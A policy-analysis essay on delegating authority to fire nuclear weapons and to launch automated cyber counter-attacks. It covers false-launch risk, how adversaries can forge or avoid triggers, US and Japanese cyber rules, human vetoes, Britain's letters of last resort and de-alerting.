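Suppose two rivals each have a delegated system with a 0.1% chance of a needless launch every year. Each system has a 4.9% chance of at least one needless launch in fifty years. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches needlessly in that time is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

The harm from each launch may rise too. If only one side has delegated, the other side's leaders can suspect that a single explosion was a mistake and hold their fire. If both have delegated, a commander may have instructions to retaliate, and one error then devastates both countries.

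The two systems are unlikely to be independent. If both misread the same natural event, such as a solar storm, their errors will tend to fall in the same years. That overlap lowers the chance of at least one needless launch towards 4.9%, though it makes a launch by both more likely. The total risk grows when an alarm on one side makes the other side more likely to fire.

Schelling's theory of warning systems explains how mutual fear can compound. A government can set its system to react to weaker evidence, which means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. The more it fears an attack, including a mistaken one, the more sensitive it will usually make the system. That raises the risk for its rival, which responds in the same way, though it may sometimes do the opposite because a mistaken attack on an alert enemy has worse consequences. Fear compounds in this model because each side is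 adjusting its chance of a mistake rather than choosing between war and peace.

Suppose that whenever one side's yearly risk of a needless launch rises by 1 percentage point, the other resets its triggers and raises its own risk by half a point. Each side's risk then settles at 0.2% a year instead of 0.1%, and the chance of a launch by either over fifty years is about 18%. If each responds with 0.8 of a point, the risk settles at 0.5% a year and the fifty-year chance is about 39%. If each responds with a full point or more, the risk keeps climbing.

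Nobody knows the size of these responses, but they are probably larger in a crisis than in a quiet year. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that people are more likely to mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack when tension is high. A yearly average therefore does not show how much of the danger falls in a few weeks of crisis.

Both governments would be safer if they both made their systems less sensitive. Schelling compares them to two armed watchmen patrolling the same building, each inclined to shoot at any figure in the dark. An agreement is hard to enforce because neither government can see how long the other's officers will wait to confirm a warning, and cheating may go undetected until a war starts. Limits on secret instructions to a delegate would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

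Schelling suggests that a state could visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, to give its opponent less reason to pre-empt. The richer side might even pay to improve the other's warning system. He compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

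### How often states pre-empt

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. According to an article for the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, he counted three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. There should be many more if mutual fear caused wars as easily as these models allow. The article suggests that pre-emptive wars are rare because governments can seldom tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself. In the first-strike game, this would mean that q rarely gets near the threshold.

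Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* uses bargaining theory to explain that a first-strike advantage causes war by itself only if it outweighs the costs of fighting. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from a war, so both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to fighting. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, each demands at least 46, and the acceptable splits shrink to those between 46–54 and 54–46. If it raises the chance to 65%, each demands at least 55, and no split satisfies both. The smaller advantage does not cause a war by itself, but it leaves less room for a settlement if something else goes wrong, an effect Reiter's count would miss.

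*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher best estimate, 29% of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon's time. But this figure includes preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects its enemy to be stronger in later years, so it does not contradict Reiter. The longer record gives his scepticism some support. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that war has been less frequent when the offensive had the greater advantage, contrary to Robert Jervis's influential argument that wars are more likely when attacking is easy and effective.

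Reiter's evidence gives good reason to doubt that fear alone will turn an ordinary crisis into war. An officer who thinks an attack is imminent because tension is high should remember how rarely an attack has followed. This rarity is also a reason for a strict trigger.

The rarity of pre-emptive wars is much weaker evidence that delegated nuclear forces are safe. None of the three wars began between two nuclear-armed states, and the governments involved had far longer to decide than the minutes a missile warning allows. Nuclear war would also be so destructive that even a small chance of it could be unacceptable. Three wars in a century is a worldwide rate of 3% a year. If nuclear pre-emption happened at a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one case in fifty years would be about 14%.

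The absence of nuclear war so far does not prove that the risk of pre-emption is low. Two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and that many years without a nuclear attack can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a constant yearly rate of attack above about 4%. Some of the restraint may also have had causes that would not apply to a new nuclear state. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes America's failure to exploit its early nuclear monopoly mainly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

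Reiter counted wars that governments chose to start, but a nuclear war might begin without such a choice. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models a crisis in which neither side values the prize enough to launch a deliberate nuclear first strike, but either may fight a conventional war that could become nuclear. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, which a state does not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without knowing it is crossing the other side's limit. They know of no accidental war, but say accidents have often raised tensions. A commander with delegated authority could cause either kind of escalation, and counting past pre-emptive wars cannot measure that risk.

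### Forces that do not need to hurry

A government can protect its weapons to make retaliation more certain without authorising anyone to fire early. Schelling argues that the balance between two nuclear powers is stable only when neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compares an unstable balance to a gunfight in a Western, where each man has reason to draw first because either can kill the other. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with good aim, neither would gain anything by drawing first.

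In the first-strike game, protecting weapons can raise the opponent's losses from 40 and 60 to 80 and 90, and the threshold to 0.89, just as a believable delegation would. Unlike delegation, hiding missiles or sending submarines to sea does not by itself give more people the power to start a war, so q need not rise. The government also loses less by checking an alarm, because its weapons will still be there if the alarm proves real. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash.

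He notes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 if only a tenth of those would survive. Either force leaves 200 for retaliation, but the larger one could send ten times as many on a first strike. Its owner would also be under pressure to get the bombers off the ground at the first warning. A smaller, safer force therefore gives both sides less reason to hurry.

Both states need weapons that can survive a first strike. If only one has them, the other may still fear a disarming strike and delegate authority to its commanders, whose mistakes could endanger both states. Each state therefore has an interest in the safety of its enemy's retaliatory weapons. Horowitz and colleagues write that once the United States and the Soviet Union each recognised that the other could retaliate, both gave pre-emption a smaller role in their war plans.

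Forces that can survive a first strike can be expensive, and new technology may make them more vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help a state find and track mobile missiles and submarines, although a disarming strike would need their positions in real time. They think such systems are more likely to be seen as a threat to retaliatory forces than to be one. A state that mistakenly believed its forces were vulnerable would still have a renewed reason to delegate.

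Secure retaliation may also encourage smaller conflicts. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) associates a move from nuclear instability to stability with a 950% rise in the probability that two states have a militarised dispute, which can involve threats of force as well as fighting. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which states that are less afraid of nuclear war may take more risks below that level. More disputes would give a delegated system more chances to make a mistake, so a state that builds survivable forces but keeps its old delegations could lose part of the benefit.

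Weapons that survive an attack still need someone to order their use. With protected communications and a clear line of succession, a surviving leader may be able to give that order. If these might fail, some delegation is still necessary, but a submarine that is hard to find can wait for days while its crew looks for other evidence that the government is gone. The rule for firing can then require both lost contact and a confirmed attack, as the Joint Chiefs' orders did, rather than a few minutes of radar data.

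## Triggers that an adversary can set off or avoid

Requiring both lost contact and a confirmed attack protects against faulty equipment, but an adversary who knows the rule may try to fake or hide those conditions. An adversary can exploit a trigger by setting off the response on purpose, by doing harm that falls just short of the trigger, or by using the trigger to make two other parties fight.

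### Setting off the response on purpose

An adversary who deliberately sets off a trigger wants the response, usually because it will hurt the trigger's owner or somebody the owner deals with. Suppose a criminal wants to cut a hospital off from its drug supplier. Breaking into either network may be hard. But if the supplier's computers disconnect any customer that appears to attack them, the criminal only has to make it look as if the hospital is attacking.

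The forger needs to know what the trigger reacts to and whom the response will hit. If a forgery costs c and works with probability s, and the response is worth g to the forger, an attempt pays when

sg > c.

A forger who would gain 20 from a day's disconnection will spend 1 on an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success, because the average gain of 2 is more than the 1 spent.

The owner can lower s with better sensors, or lower g with a milder response. If the supplier's program reconnects the hospital after ten minutes unless a person confirms the attack, g may fall below 1, and the forgery is then not worth attempting even if it always works. An owner whose response is irreversible cannot lower g this way and has to rely on better sensors.

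### Staying just below the trigger

An attacker who wants to avoid the response needs to know the threshold that triggers it. Suppose a government orders its cyber command to strike back at once against any intrusion that does more than 100 units of damage. An attacker who does 95 units every month does 1,140 in a year without triggering a response. Lowering the threshold to 50 would limit the damage to 600 units a year at the same monthly rate, but ordinary faults and petty crimes would then trigger the response more often.

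Keeping secret the level of damage that triggers a response can limit how much damage an attacker does. Suppose the attacker gains as much as the victim loses, would lose 200 if the response came, and knows only that the trigger level is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. Each unit of damage above 50 gains the attacker 1 but adds two percentage points to the chance of a response, an expected loss of 4. The attacker does best to stop at 50, even if the true level is 100.

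Keeping the trigger secret works less well when the response is mild, because an intruder can test an automatic block repeatedly and lose almost nothing. Seven tests are enough to find a threshold between 0 and 100 to within 1 point, if each test halves the remaining range. An adversary can't safely search for the trigger of a nuclear retaliation this way, because a test that crosses the threshold may set off the retaliation.

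An attacker benefits from staying below the trigger when small gains add up to something it wants. This does not help an attacker that needs a single large strike, such as one that destroys an enemy's missiles.

### Making two others fight

A third party that wants two rivals to weaken each other can attack one and make the attack look like the other's work, so that the victim's delegate retaliates against the wrong state. Strategists call the resulting war a catalytic war. The instigator has to know what evidence of the attack's source the victim would accept, and whether the accused state would fight back or try to explain itself. It also has to expect to stay out of the war, which rules out most neighbours of two nuclear powers.

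Suppose the instigator would gain 50 from the war, lose 5 by making the forgery, and lose another 200 if exposed. With a 30% chance of success and a 2% chance of exposure, the average gain is 15 and the average loss is 9, so the attempt is worthwhile. If the victim has to confirm the source before retaliating, the chance of success might fall to 10% and the chance of exposure might rise to 10%. The average gain is then 5 and the average loss is 25.

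Feaver and Geers mention a direct line that the United States and Russia created in 2013 between senior officials responsible for cyber security. Such a line lets an accused government deny an attack before anyone retaliates, unless an automatic system has already struck back. A guilty government would deny it too, but the call at least gives the victim a reason to recheck the evidence.

### Why extra sensors may not stop deception

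Two-out-of-three voting relies on sensors seldom making errors at the same time, but an adversary can cause simultaneous errors. The table shows the chance of fooling the vote when each sensor requires a separate trick that succeeds or fails independently, and when one trick works on all three.

| Chance of deceiving one sensor | Separate trick for each sensor | One trick for all three |
|---|---|---|
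| 1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 80% |

Majority voting among three sensors does not help against an adversary who can deceive each sensor half the time, and it is worse than a single sensor against one who can deceive each sensor more often than that. If the same trick works on all three, voting never helps. For example, three programs that identify a sender by the address on its messages will all accept the same false address.

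The sensors' record in normal use can't be used to estimate how likely an adversary is to succeed in setting off or avoiding the trigger, because the adversary can practise on a copy of the equipment and wait for conditions in which the trick works.

The voting rule also affects which adversary has the easier task. If all three sensors must agree, someone who wants to set off the response has to fool all three, while someone who wants to prevent it has to blind only one. If any one sensor is enough, an adversary can set off the response by fooling one but has to blind all three to prevent it.

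An adversary will find it harder to fool several sensors at the same time if they work in different ways. The best check is often one the adversary cannot reach, such as a telephone call to the hospital, which is slow but unaffected by forged network traffic.

### Blocking an attack and striking back

The sender of an internet message can sometimes falsify the address it appears to come from. An attacker can therefore choose whom a program blocks if it blocks every address it sees on hostile traffic. The attacker might cut a bank off from its customers, or a company from the service that sends its security updates. The program's owner can make this harder by requiring an exchange of messages before treating an address as genuine, because the replies go to the address's real holder. This precaution fails if the attacker has taken over a computer that uses the address, because the hostile traffic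 then does come from there.

Blocking the hospital's computer in that case still stops the attack, although it may also delay the hospital's work. Feaver and Geers point out that defenders can stop most cyber attacks, at least temporarily, without knowing who the attackers are, where they are or what they want. Defenders who strike back need to know much more, because they damage someone else's computer.

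Suppose an attack is certainly under way. Blocking it costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, so it is worthwhile whoever is responsible. A counter-attack would prevent a further loss of 20 if it hit the attacker's own machine, but would do 100 of harm if it hit an innocent party's. If a is the probability that the target is the right one, the counter-attack is worthwhile only when

20a > 100(1 − a),

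which means when a is above 83%. An adversary who can choose the false source will also tend to choose one where a mistake does the most harm, so an average over possible mistakes would understate the danger.

The two actions also differ in urgency. A block is most useful in the first seconds. Retaliation requires the most certainty about the source, but there is usually time to identify it. Feaver and Geers note that Iran may have taken two years to answer Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at its nuclear programme. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures, President Obama promised a response at a time and place of America's choosing. The hard case is a strike on a foreign computer to stop an attack still in progress, because the source must be identified quickly.

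### Nuclear and cyber pre-delegation compared

Feaver and Geers (2017) compared nuclear and cyber attacks to see whether the case for pre-delegation carries over from nuclear to cyber. They found that it does in three respects: speed, surprise and the need for specialists.

Nuclear and cyber attacks can both surprise leaders and happen too fast for them to respond. Antivirus companies were routinely collecting more than 100,000 samples of malicious code a day, and the most advanced attacks exploited flaws that only the attacker knew about. Leaders would therefore struggle to write conditions as careful as those in nuclear instructions, and Feaver and Geers think cyber instructions might have to be more permissive. Looser wording leaves an adversary fewer specific conditions to set off or avoid, but allows the delegate more room for error.

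Few political leaders understand hacking as well as they understand air strikes. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, said in 2010 that a president could order the bombing of a factory at any time, while a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years to prepare. Instructions written well before a crisis would let leaders decide calmly what they want to achieve. But they would have to delegate authority further down the chain of command than they did for nuclear weapons, to people they know less well.

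Attribution, or establishing who is responsible, is harder for a cyberattack than for a missile attack. A ballistic missile can be traced to its launch point, but most cyber investigations end at a hacked and abandoned computer. In 2008 the American military found malicious code on the systems of its Central Command. It suspected a foreign intelligence service but could not identify the culprit precisely. It could still defend itself, because it knew the code had arrived on a flash drive, and the Pentagon banned flash drives across its operations worldwide.

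Nuclear and cyber pre-delegation also differ in the impact of the attacks they address. Leaders accepted nuclear pre-delegation as insurance against an unlikely attack that might have destroyed the country. Cyber attacks happen every day, and the country tolerates most of them. Feaver and Geers conclude that the always/never dilemma does not arise in the same way, and that cyber commanders should find it harder than nuclear commanders did to persuade leaders to accept the risks of pre-delegation.

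They therefore favour delegating defence much more than attack, and suspect that even delegating defence may be unnecessary, because network administrators already have the authority to block hostile traffic. Dismantling a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, usually takes evidence and court orders, so it seldom happens in real time. If a commander has no time to consult anyone, they would allow a damaging counter-strike only if nothing else could stop a grievous attack. Even then, the commander should first try discarding the hostile traffic, then stopping only the malicious program on the attacking computer, and should shut down the whole computer only if both fail. Significant retaliation should require positively identifying the attacker.

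The argument that defenders have time because an operation takes many steps at human speed is weaker when attackers automate more of those steps. This strengthens the case for automatic blocking but not for automatic retaliation, since a faster attack is no easier to trace.

Feaver and Geers would also like the rules to be public, so that attackers know which lines they must not cross. This may deter serious attacks, but everyone would also learn how much they can do without provoking a response. A government could publish the kinds of harm it will respond to and keep the exact threshold secret, but it would lose some of the clarity Feaver and Geers want. They also note that nuclear delegation spread beyond defensive weapons during the Cold War, and warn that cyber delegation is even more likely to spread because cyber weapons are less destructive.

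### MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* magazine about a programme called MonsterMind. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces part of the magazine's account. MonsterMind would look for traffic that suggested a foreign cyber attack and block it at the point of entry, as other programs had done for decades, but it would then counterattack without human involvement.

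Snowden objected that the NSA's planned automated program could misidentify the source of an attack, because attackers often route their traffic through third countries (The Moscow Times, 2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* mentions the risk of accidentally starting a war.

MonsterMind would have struck back automatically on a trigger suited to actions that need very little evidence of an attack's source, although striking back needs strong evidence. Anyone who could forge the source could have chosen the target of an American counter-attack, which is what the instigator of a catalytic war wants to do. The reports rest on Snowden's account of a plan and do not establish that the software ever struck back, so they are better evidence that the idea tempted planners than that anyone adopted it.

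### American delegation since 2018

The delegation the United States has acknowledged is to a person. In 2018 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for urgent military operations in cyberspace. According to Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, whoever receives the authority can make decisions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council. This saves the time that several departments would have spent reaching agreement.

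The government kept the text secret. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*, even Congress did not see it for over a year. After reading it, Congressman Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. Adversaries know that the defence secretary can hold this power, which may deter them, but they cannot learn from the public descriptions exactly what would prompt its use.

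The Biden administration later prepared a revision. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon would have to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and that other agencies could formally object. Those checks are better suited to operations that take months to prepare than to emergencies.

Another memorandum, which Trump signed on 12 August 2026, allows vetted private companies to take part in operations against foreign criminal networks. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) reports that a company needs written approval from the programme's two directors before it acts. The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has hit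 an American system by mistake must stop and report it at once.

The memorandum thus lets more people carry out operations without giving them emergency authority. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the memorandum echoes the approval process of NSPM-13 and seems to avoid authorising companies to "hack back" on their own.

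Approval from senior officials does not solve the problem of attribution if they rely on the company's evidence. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and mistaken targets. Nick Carr of Microsoft, who ran a team investigating cyber crime for almost four years, warned that few organisations can repeatedly identify the culprits correctly, and that people are "regularly and willingly wrong" about important incidents. Such mistakes could be more dangerous if the response is physical. According to TechRadar's *Japan joins list of countries turning towards offensive cyber operations*, the administration says in its National Cyber Strategy that the United States will not confine its responses to cyberspace.

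### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has put its rules for delegated cyber operations into public law. In May 2025 its parliament passed two acts that allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter a hostile server and neutralise it, for example by deleting a malicious program. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that the power took effect on 1 October 2026. The police handle most attacks and the Self-Defense Forces join them in serious cases, according to *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* by the news agency Jiji.

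The Japanese government's bill, the Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, allows only specially designated police officers to order whoever runs a computer to remove a threat, or to remove it remotely themselves. The trigger is traffic or data that an attacker is using, or that officers suspect an attacker is using, together with an urgent need to prevent grave harm to life, health or property.

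An independent commission must normally approve the step beforehand. The officer may act without approval if there is no time to get it, for example when a computer is already sending traffic that could seriously disrupt an important system. The officer must then promptly notify the commission, which checks whether the action was proper.

If there is no good reason to believe that the computer is in Japan, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister. The bill makes no exception for cases where time is short. A guideline on using the power from Japan's National Security Council, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), adds that the council will discuss the policy for any action against a computer abroad. This step is meant mainly for campaigns, in which one group keeps attacking the same kind of target. Ministers can then settle the policy once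 and leave officials to arrange the individual operations quickly.

This division is sensible for a long campaign. A sudden attack is harder to handle, because the exception for urgent cases applies once hostile traffic is arriving, and an adversary can send that traffic from somebody else's hijacked server. The commission's later review may improve the next decision, but it cannot prevent damage to that server. For computers abroad, consulting the foreign minister protects better against a forged source, if the consultation involves a real check.

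Most cases are likely to involve such computers. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) cites Japanese figures in which 99.4% of attack traffic came from foreign addresses, although an address shows only where traffic appears to come from. The government's new powers to collect communications data should help it trace attacks, but it will not be able to use them until November 2027.

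Operators of important infrastructure must now report attacks, and Recorded Future also expects intruders to get around the law by entering through foreign subsidiaries, smaller suppliers or individual employees, whom the duty does not cover. Recorded Future sells security services, but its forecast follows the same logic as staying below a threshold. SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reports that breaches at dozens of companies and government agencies led Japan to announce emergency measures in November 2026. The power to neutralise servers was then only five weeks old, so the breaches are not a fair test of it.

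Attribution also affects whether an operation is lawful. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, notes that some governments would regard entering a server on their territory as a breach of sovereignty. Japan might justify such an entry as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity. A countermeasure must respond to a wrongful act by the state it affects, so a false attribution undermines that justification. Necessity requires a grave and imminent danger, but does not require that state to be at fault. Yamaguchi recommends graduated plans for different kinds of attack, and testing beforehand to keep the effects within the intended limits.

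### When inaction is the default

If a system withholds permission whenever the evidence is poor, an opponent can block its action by making the evidence poor on purpose. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examines this problem in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target its commander has approved in advance. If it loses its data link and its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, its software withdraws permission to attack. An opponent who knows this has a reason to jam continuously and create an area where the weapon will not attack.

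Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that a weapon with unchanged permissions would still be jammed and would attack on worse evidence. He would withdraw only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence. The weapon could still navigate, follow a target and relay data. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

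Oktenli is more concerned about how a weapon regains permission. If a single good reading restores it, an opponent can influence when the weapon may fire by briefly pausing the jamming. He would therefore have permission lapse at once and return only after the evidence had stayed good for some time, or after an operator or another independent source had confirmed it.

His reply is persuasive against leaving permissions unchanged, but it does not remove the sanctuary. A slow recovery can even make the sanctuary easier to maintain. If a weapon needs 30 seconds of good evidence before it may attack, an opponent can keep it from attacking by jamming for one second in every 30, or about 3% of the time. Oktenli accepts that the recovery rule should depend on the weapon. A munition circling near civilians can wait, but a short-range defence facing a mass attack may lose what it is protecting if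 it waits.

An adversary can also exploit rules about lost contact. If silence removes a commander's authority to retaliate, an enemy planning a real attack has a reason to jam the radio. If silence alone grants that authority, jamming could help someone who wants to provoke a needless launch. Crews on the platforms neighbouring Piper Alpha could have treated silence as a trigger more safely, because nobody stood to gain by faking it.

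## Delay, human veto and recall

Oktenli's slow return of permission is one of several ways to put a delay, or another person, between a trigger and an irreversible step. For example, an automatic fire system in a ship's engine room can release gas that smothers a fire but also kills anyone still inside.

| Device | In the engine room | Error it reduces | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible step first | Cut the fuel and close the vents before releasing gas | False alarms, and misses too if the step slows the fire | The time the step takes |
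| Waiting period | Sound a siren and hold the gas for 30 seconds | False alarms | The full wait, every time |
| Human veto | Let an engineer cancel the release | False alarms | The time the engineer has to object |
| Recall | Shut the valve once gas has begun to flow | Part of the harm from false alarms | None at the start |
| Expiry | Arm the system for one voyage, after which someone must re-arm it | False alarms outside that period | None until it lapses, after which the system cannot act |

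Each device except the reversible step makes false alarms less harmful but leads to more misses, because it can also prevent a necessary action.

A veto also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. If the gas flows unless the engineer cancels it, the system can still save the ship when he is unconscious, which it could not do if it needed his consent. In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes requiring consent for weapons. The system would wait for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if nobody with authority had confirmed it. Minor, reversible steps, such as moving or collecting more sensor data, would need no approval.

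Whether a veto helps depends on how well its holder can tell real emergencies from false ones. Suppose again that acting does 1 unit of harm, an unchecked emergency does 50, and one alarm in ten is real. An engineer who cancels 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones prevents an average of 0.81 units of harm per alarm and adds 0.49. One who cancels half of each prevents 0.45 and adds 2.45, so his veto increases the total harm.

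In a fixed environment like the engine room, the only drawbacks of these devices are the time and money they take, and the waiting formula can show whether they are worth it. But an opponent may treat a veto as a reason to attack.

### What a veto does to a threat

If a government delegates retaliation in order to commit itself, anything that lets someone stop the retaliation weakens the commitment. How much this matters depends on how much risk it takes to deter the attacker.

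The attacker in the earlier example, with 10 to gain and 200 to lose, holds back if it puts the chance of retaliation above 5%. Suppose a machine has a 95% chance of retaliating, and the government adds an officer who can stop it. The chance of retaliation falls to 85.5% if the attacker expects the officer to veto one time in ten, and to 9.5% if it expects a veto nine times in ten. Either is enough to deter the attack. Against an attacker with 150 to gain and the same 200 to lose, however, the government needs a 75% chance of retaliation, so deterrence fails once the expected chance of a veto passes 21%.

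An officer with a veto may prevent most needless launches. If he stops nine in ten, their rate falls from 0.6% to 0.06% a year, and the system has to prevent far fewer attacks to be worth having. It is therefore usually worth accepting a small chance that he vetoes a justified launch.

The chance that the officer refuses may not be small, though. If the leaders delegated because they would be unwilling to retaliate, delegating to an officer who shares their reluctance doesn't solve the problem. If he would refuse 97% of the time, the chance of retaliation is under 3%, and even the first attacker strikes. An attacker can also bargain with the officer, or keep its first strike small enough that he hesitates.

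Some evidence suggests that sharing control does little to reduce credibility. Lewis and Tertrais compared the procedures of all nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that adversaries see those requiring a collective decision as less credible. However, adversaries rarely explain what they believe, so such evidence could be missing even if they do see them that way. In their British surveys for *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) also compared explicit nuclear threats, to be carried out by either a person or a machine, with a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use. Both kinds of explicit threat were more believable and more effective than the vague one. A leader may therefore gain credibility by stating a threat explicitly, without giving up control over carrying it out.

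### Bombers, silos and submarines

Until submarines took over in the late 1960s, Britain relied on its V-bombers to deliver nuclear weapons. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a blog post that quotes declassified government files, explains that the crews could take off, wait in the air and come home, but could not cross a set line without a further signal. The air force estimated that the bombers needed 90 seconds to take off and three minutes to get clear of their airfields, and planners expected only a few minutes' warning of missiles. Commanders could therefore save the bombers on an unconfirmed warning and leave the irreversible decision for later.

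Requiring crews to receive a further signal before they attack matters as much as their ability to turn back. If the radio fails, crews under this rule will return, whereas crews told to proceed unless recalled will attack.

Britain's nuclear bombers could be recalled after takeoff, but they still needed delegated authority. According to an official briefing from the 1980s, the head of the air force's Strike Command could order nuclear retaliation himself if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not get a decision from the political leadership. His bombers could survive only by taking off, and they would then soon run short of fuel, which set a deadline for deciding whether to attack. The head of the fleet had no such authority, because submarines carrying Polaris missiles could stay hidden and wait.

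Delaying the launch of a missile from a silo at a known location is risky because an attack could destroy it first, yet the missile cannot be recalled after launch. A government could fit it with a radio-controlled self-destruct device, but an enemy who obtained the code could then cancel the retaliation. A submarine's missile cannot be recalled either, but the crew has much less reason to fire early. The ability to delay a launch may therefore be more valuable than the ability to recall a missile.

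Sending up bombers also carries a risk that a fire system's first step doesn't. The government knows it can recall them, but an opponent sees only bombers taking off and may decide to strike before they arrive.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Each British prime minister writes identical letters by hand, telling the submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. According to Forces News, a letter is thought to give one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible.

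Under the procedure described in the 1980s briefing, a captain opened a first envelope if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. That envelope, from the head of the fleet, explained when he could open the one from the prime minister. Silence alone allowed him to read the first envelope's instructions, which is a reversible step, but did not allow him to fire.

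The letter fixes the decision in advance but hides it from the enemy. Suppose an attacker thinks the four instructions are equally likely, and expects a captain using his own judgement or under allied command to fire half the time. The attacker then puts the chance of retaliation at 50%, ten times what is needed to deter the attacker with 10 to gain. A prime minister who has secretly forbidden retaliation gets the same deterrence as one who has ordered it, and if deterrence fails, no one is killed in a pointless retaliation. This offers a way out of Kavka's paradox, because the prime minister can deter an attack without intending to retaliate.

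The bluff has the same limit as Katz's secret contracts. If a prime minister has publicly rejected retaliation, an attacker can guess what that prime minister wrote. The secret is useful only while some prime ministers might really order retaliation.

Britain protects the secrecy of prime ministers' letters to nuclear submarine captains by not keeping old ones. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence, responding to a request in July 2026, said it held no information on the command options. The Cabinet Office had said in 2015 that it did not hold the letters of earlier prime ministers. Enemies, Parliament and historians therefore cannot study how past leaders chose.

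The letters also show how authority can expire without a fixed date. According to the 1980s briefing for an incoming prime minister, Margaret Thatcher's instructions "cease to be operative". An expiry date would be riskier here, because a letter that lapsed after 30 days would fail if a war had killed everyone able to renew it. A date makes more sense for authority granted during a crisis, because it prevents commanders from keeping emergency powers for years just because nobody remembered to withdraw them. However, an opponent may mistake each renewal for preparation to attack.

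### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making a physical change, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, so that a launch takes hours, days or weeks to prepare and even the president cannot skip the wait.

Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, estimated that the United States and Russia each had about 900 warheads ready to launch within minutes. They quote a group that included General James Cartwright, a former head of American nuclear forces, as saying that warning teams may have three minutes to decide whether an attack is real. Commanders may have 30 seconds to brief the president, who has at most 12 minutes to choose a response. Supporters of de-alerting want to remove the chance of a mistaken launch in those minutes.

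In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to keep their missiles aimed at the open ocean from day to day. This reduces the harm from an accidental launch, but it does not prevent a president who believes a false warning from ordering an attack, because crews can restore the real targets within minutes.

Opponents of de-alerting fear that if a crisis begins when both sides have taken their missiles off alert, each may rush to restore them, and whoever finishes first will have a reason to strike before the other is ready. As a candidate, Barack Obama promised to work with Russia on taking missiles off alert. NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* recounts that his administration rejected the idea in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review because of this danger. Verification makes the problem harder. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1999 that many de-alerting measures were impossible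 to verify, while those the other side could check, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilising to reverse in a crisis.

Kristensen and McKinzie call the race a "straw man". Both countries already plan to send more submarines to sea and load more weapons in a crisis, which could set off the same race today. Hoover Press' *Reykjavik Revisited* makes the same point. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks present forces are free of the danger, but it does not show that de-alerting wouldn't increase it.

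They also reply that striking first would still be reckless. They imagine two countries, each with ten missiles carrying ten warheads apiece. Even if an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each enemy missile, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives to destroy ten cities.

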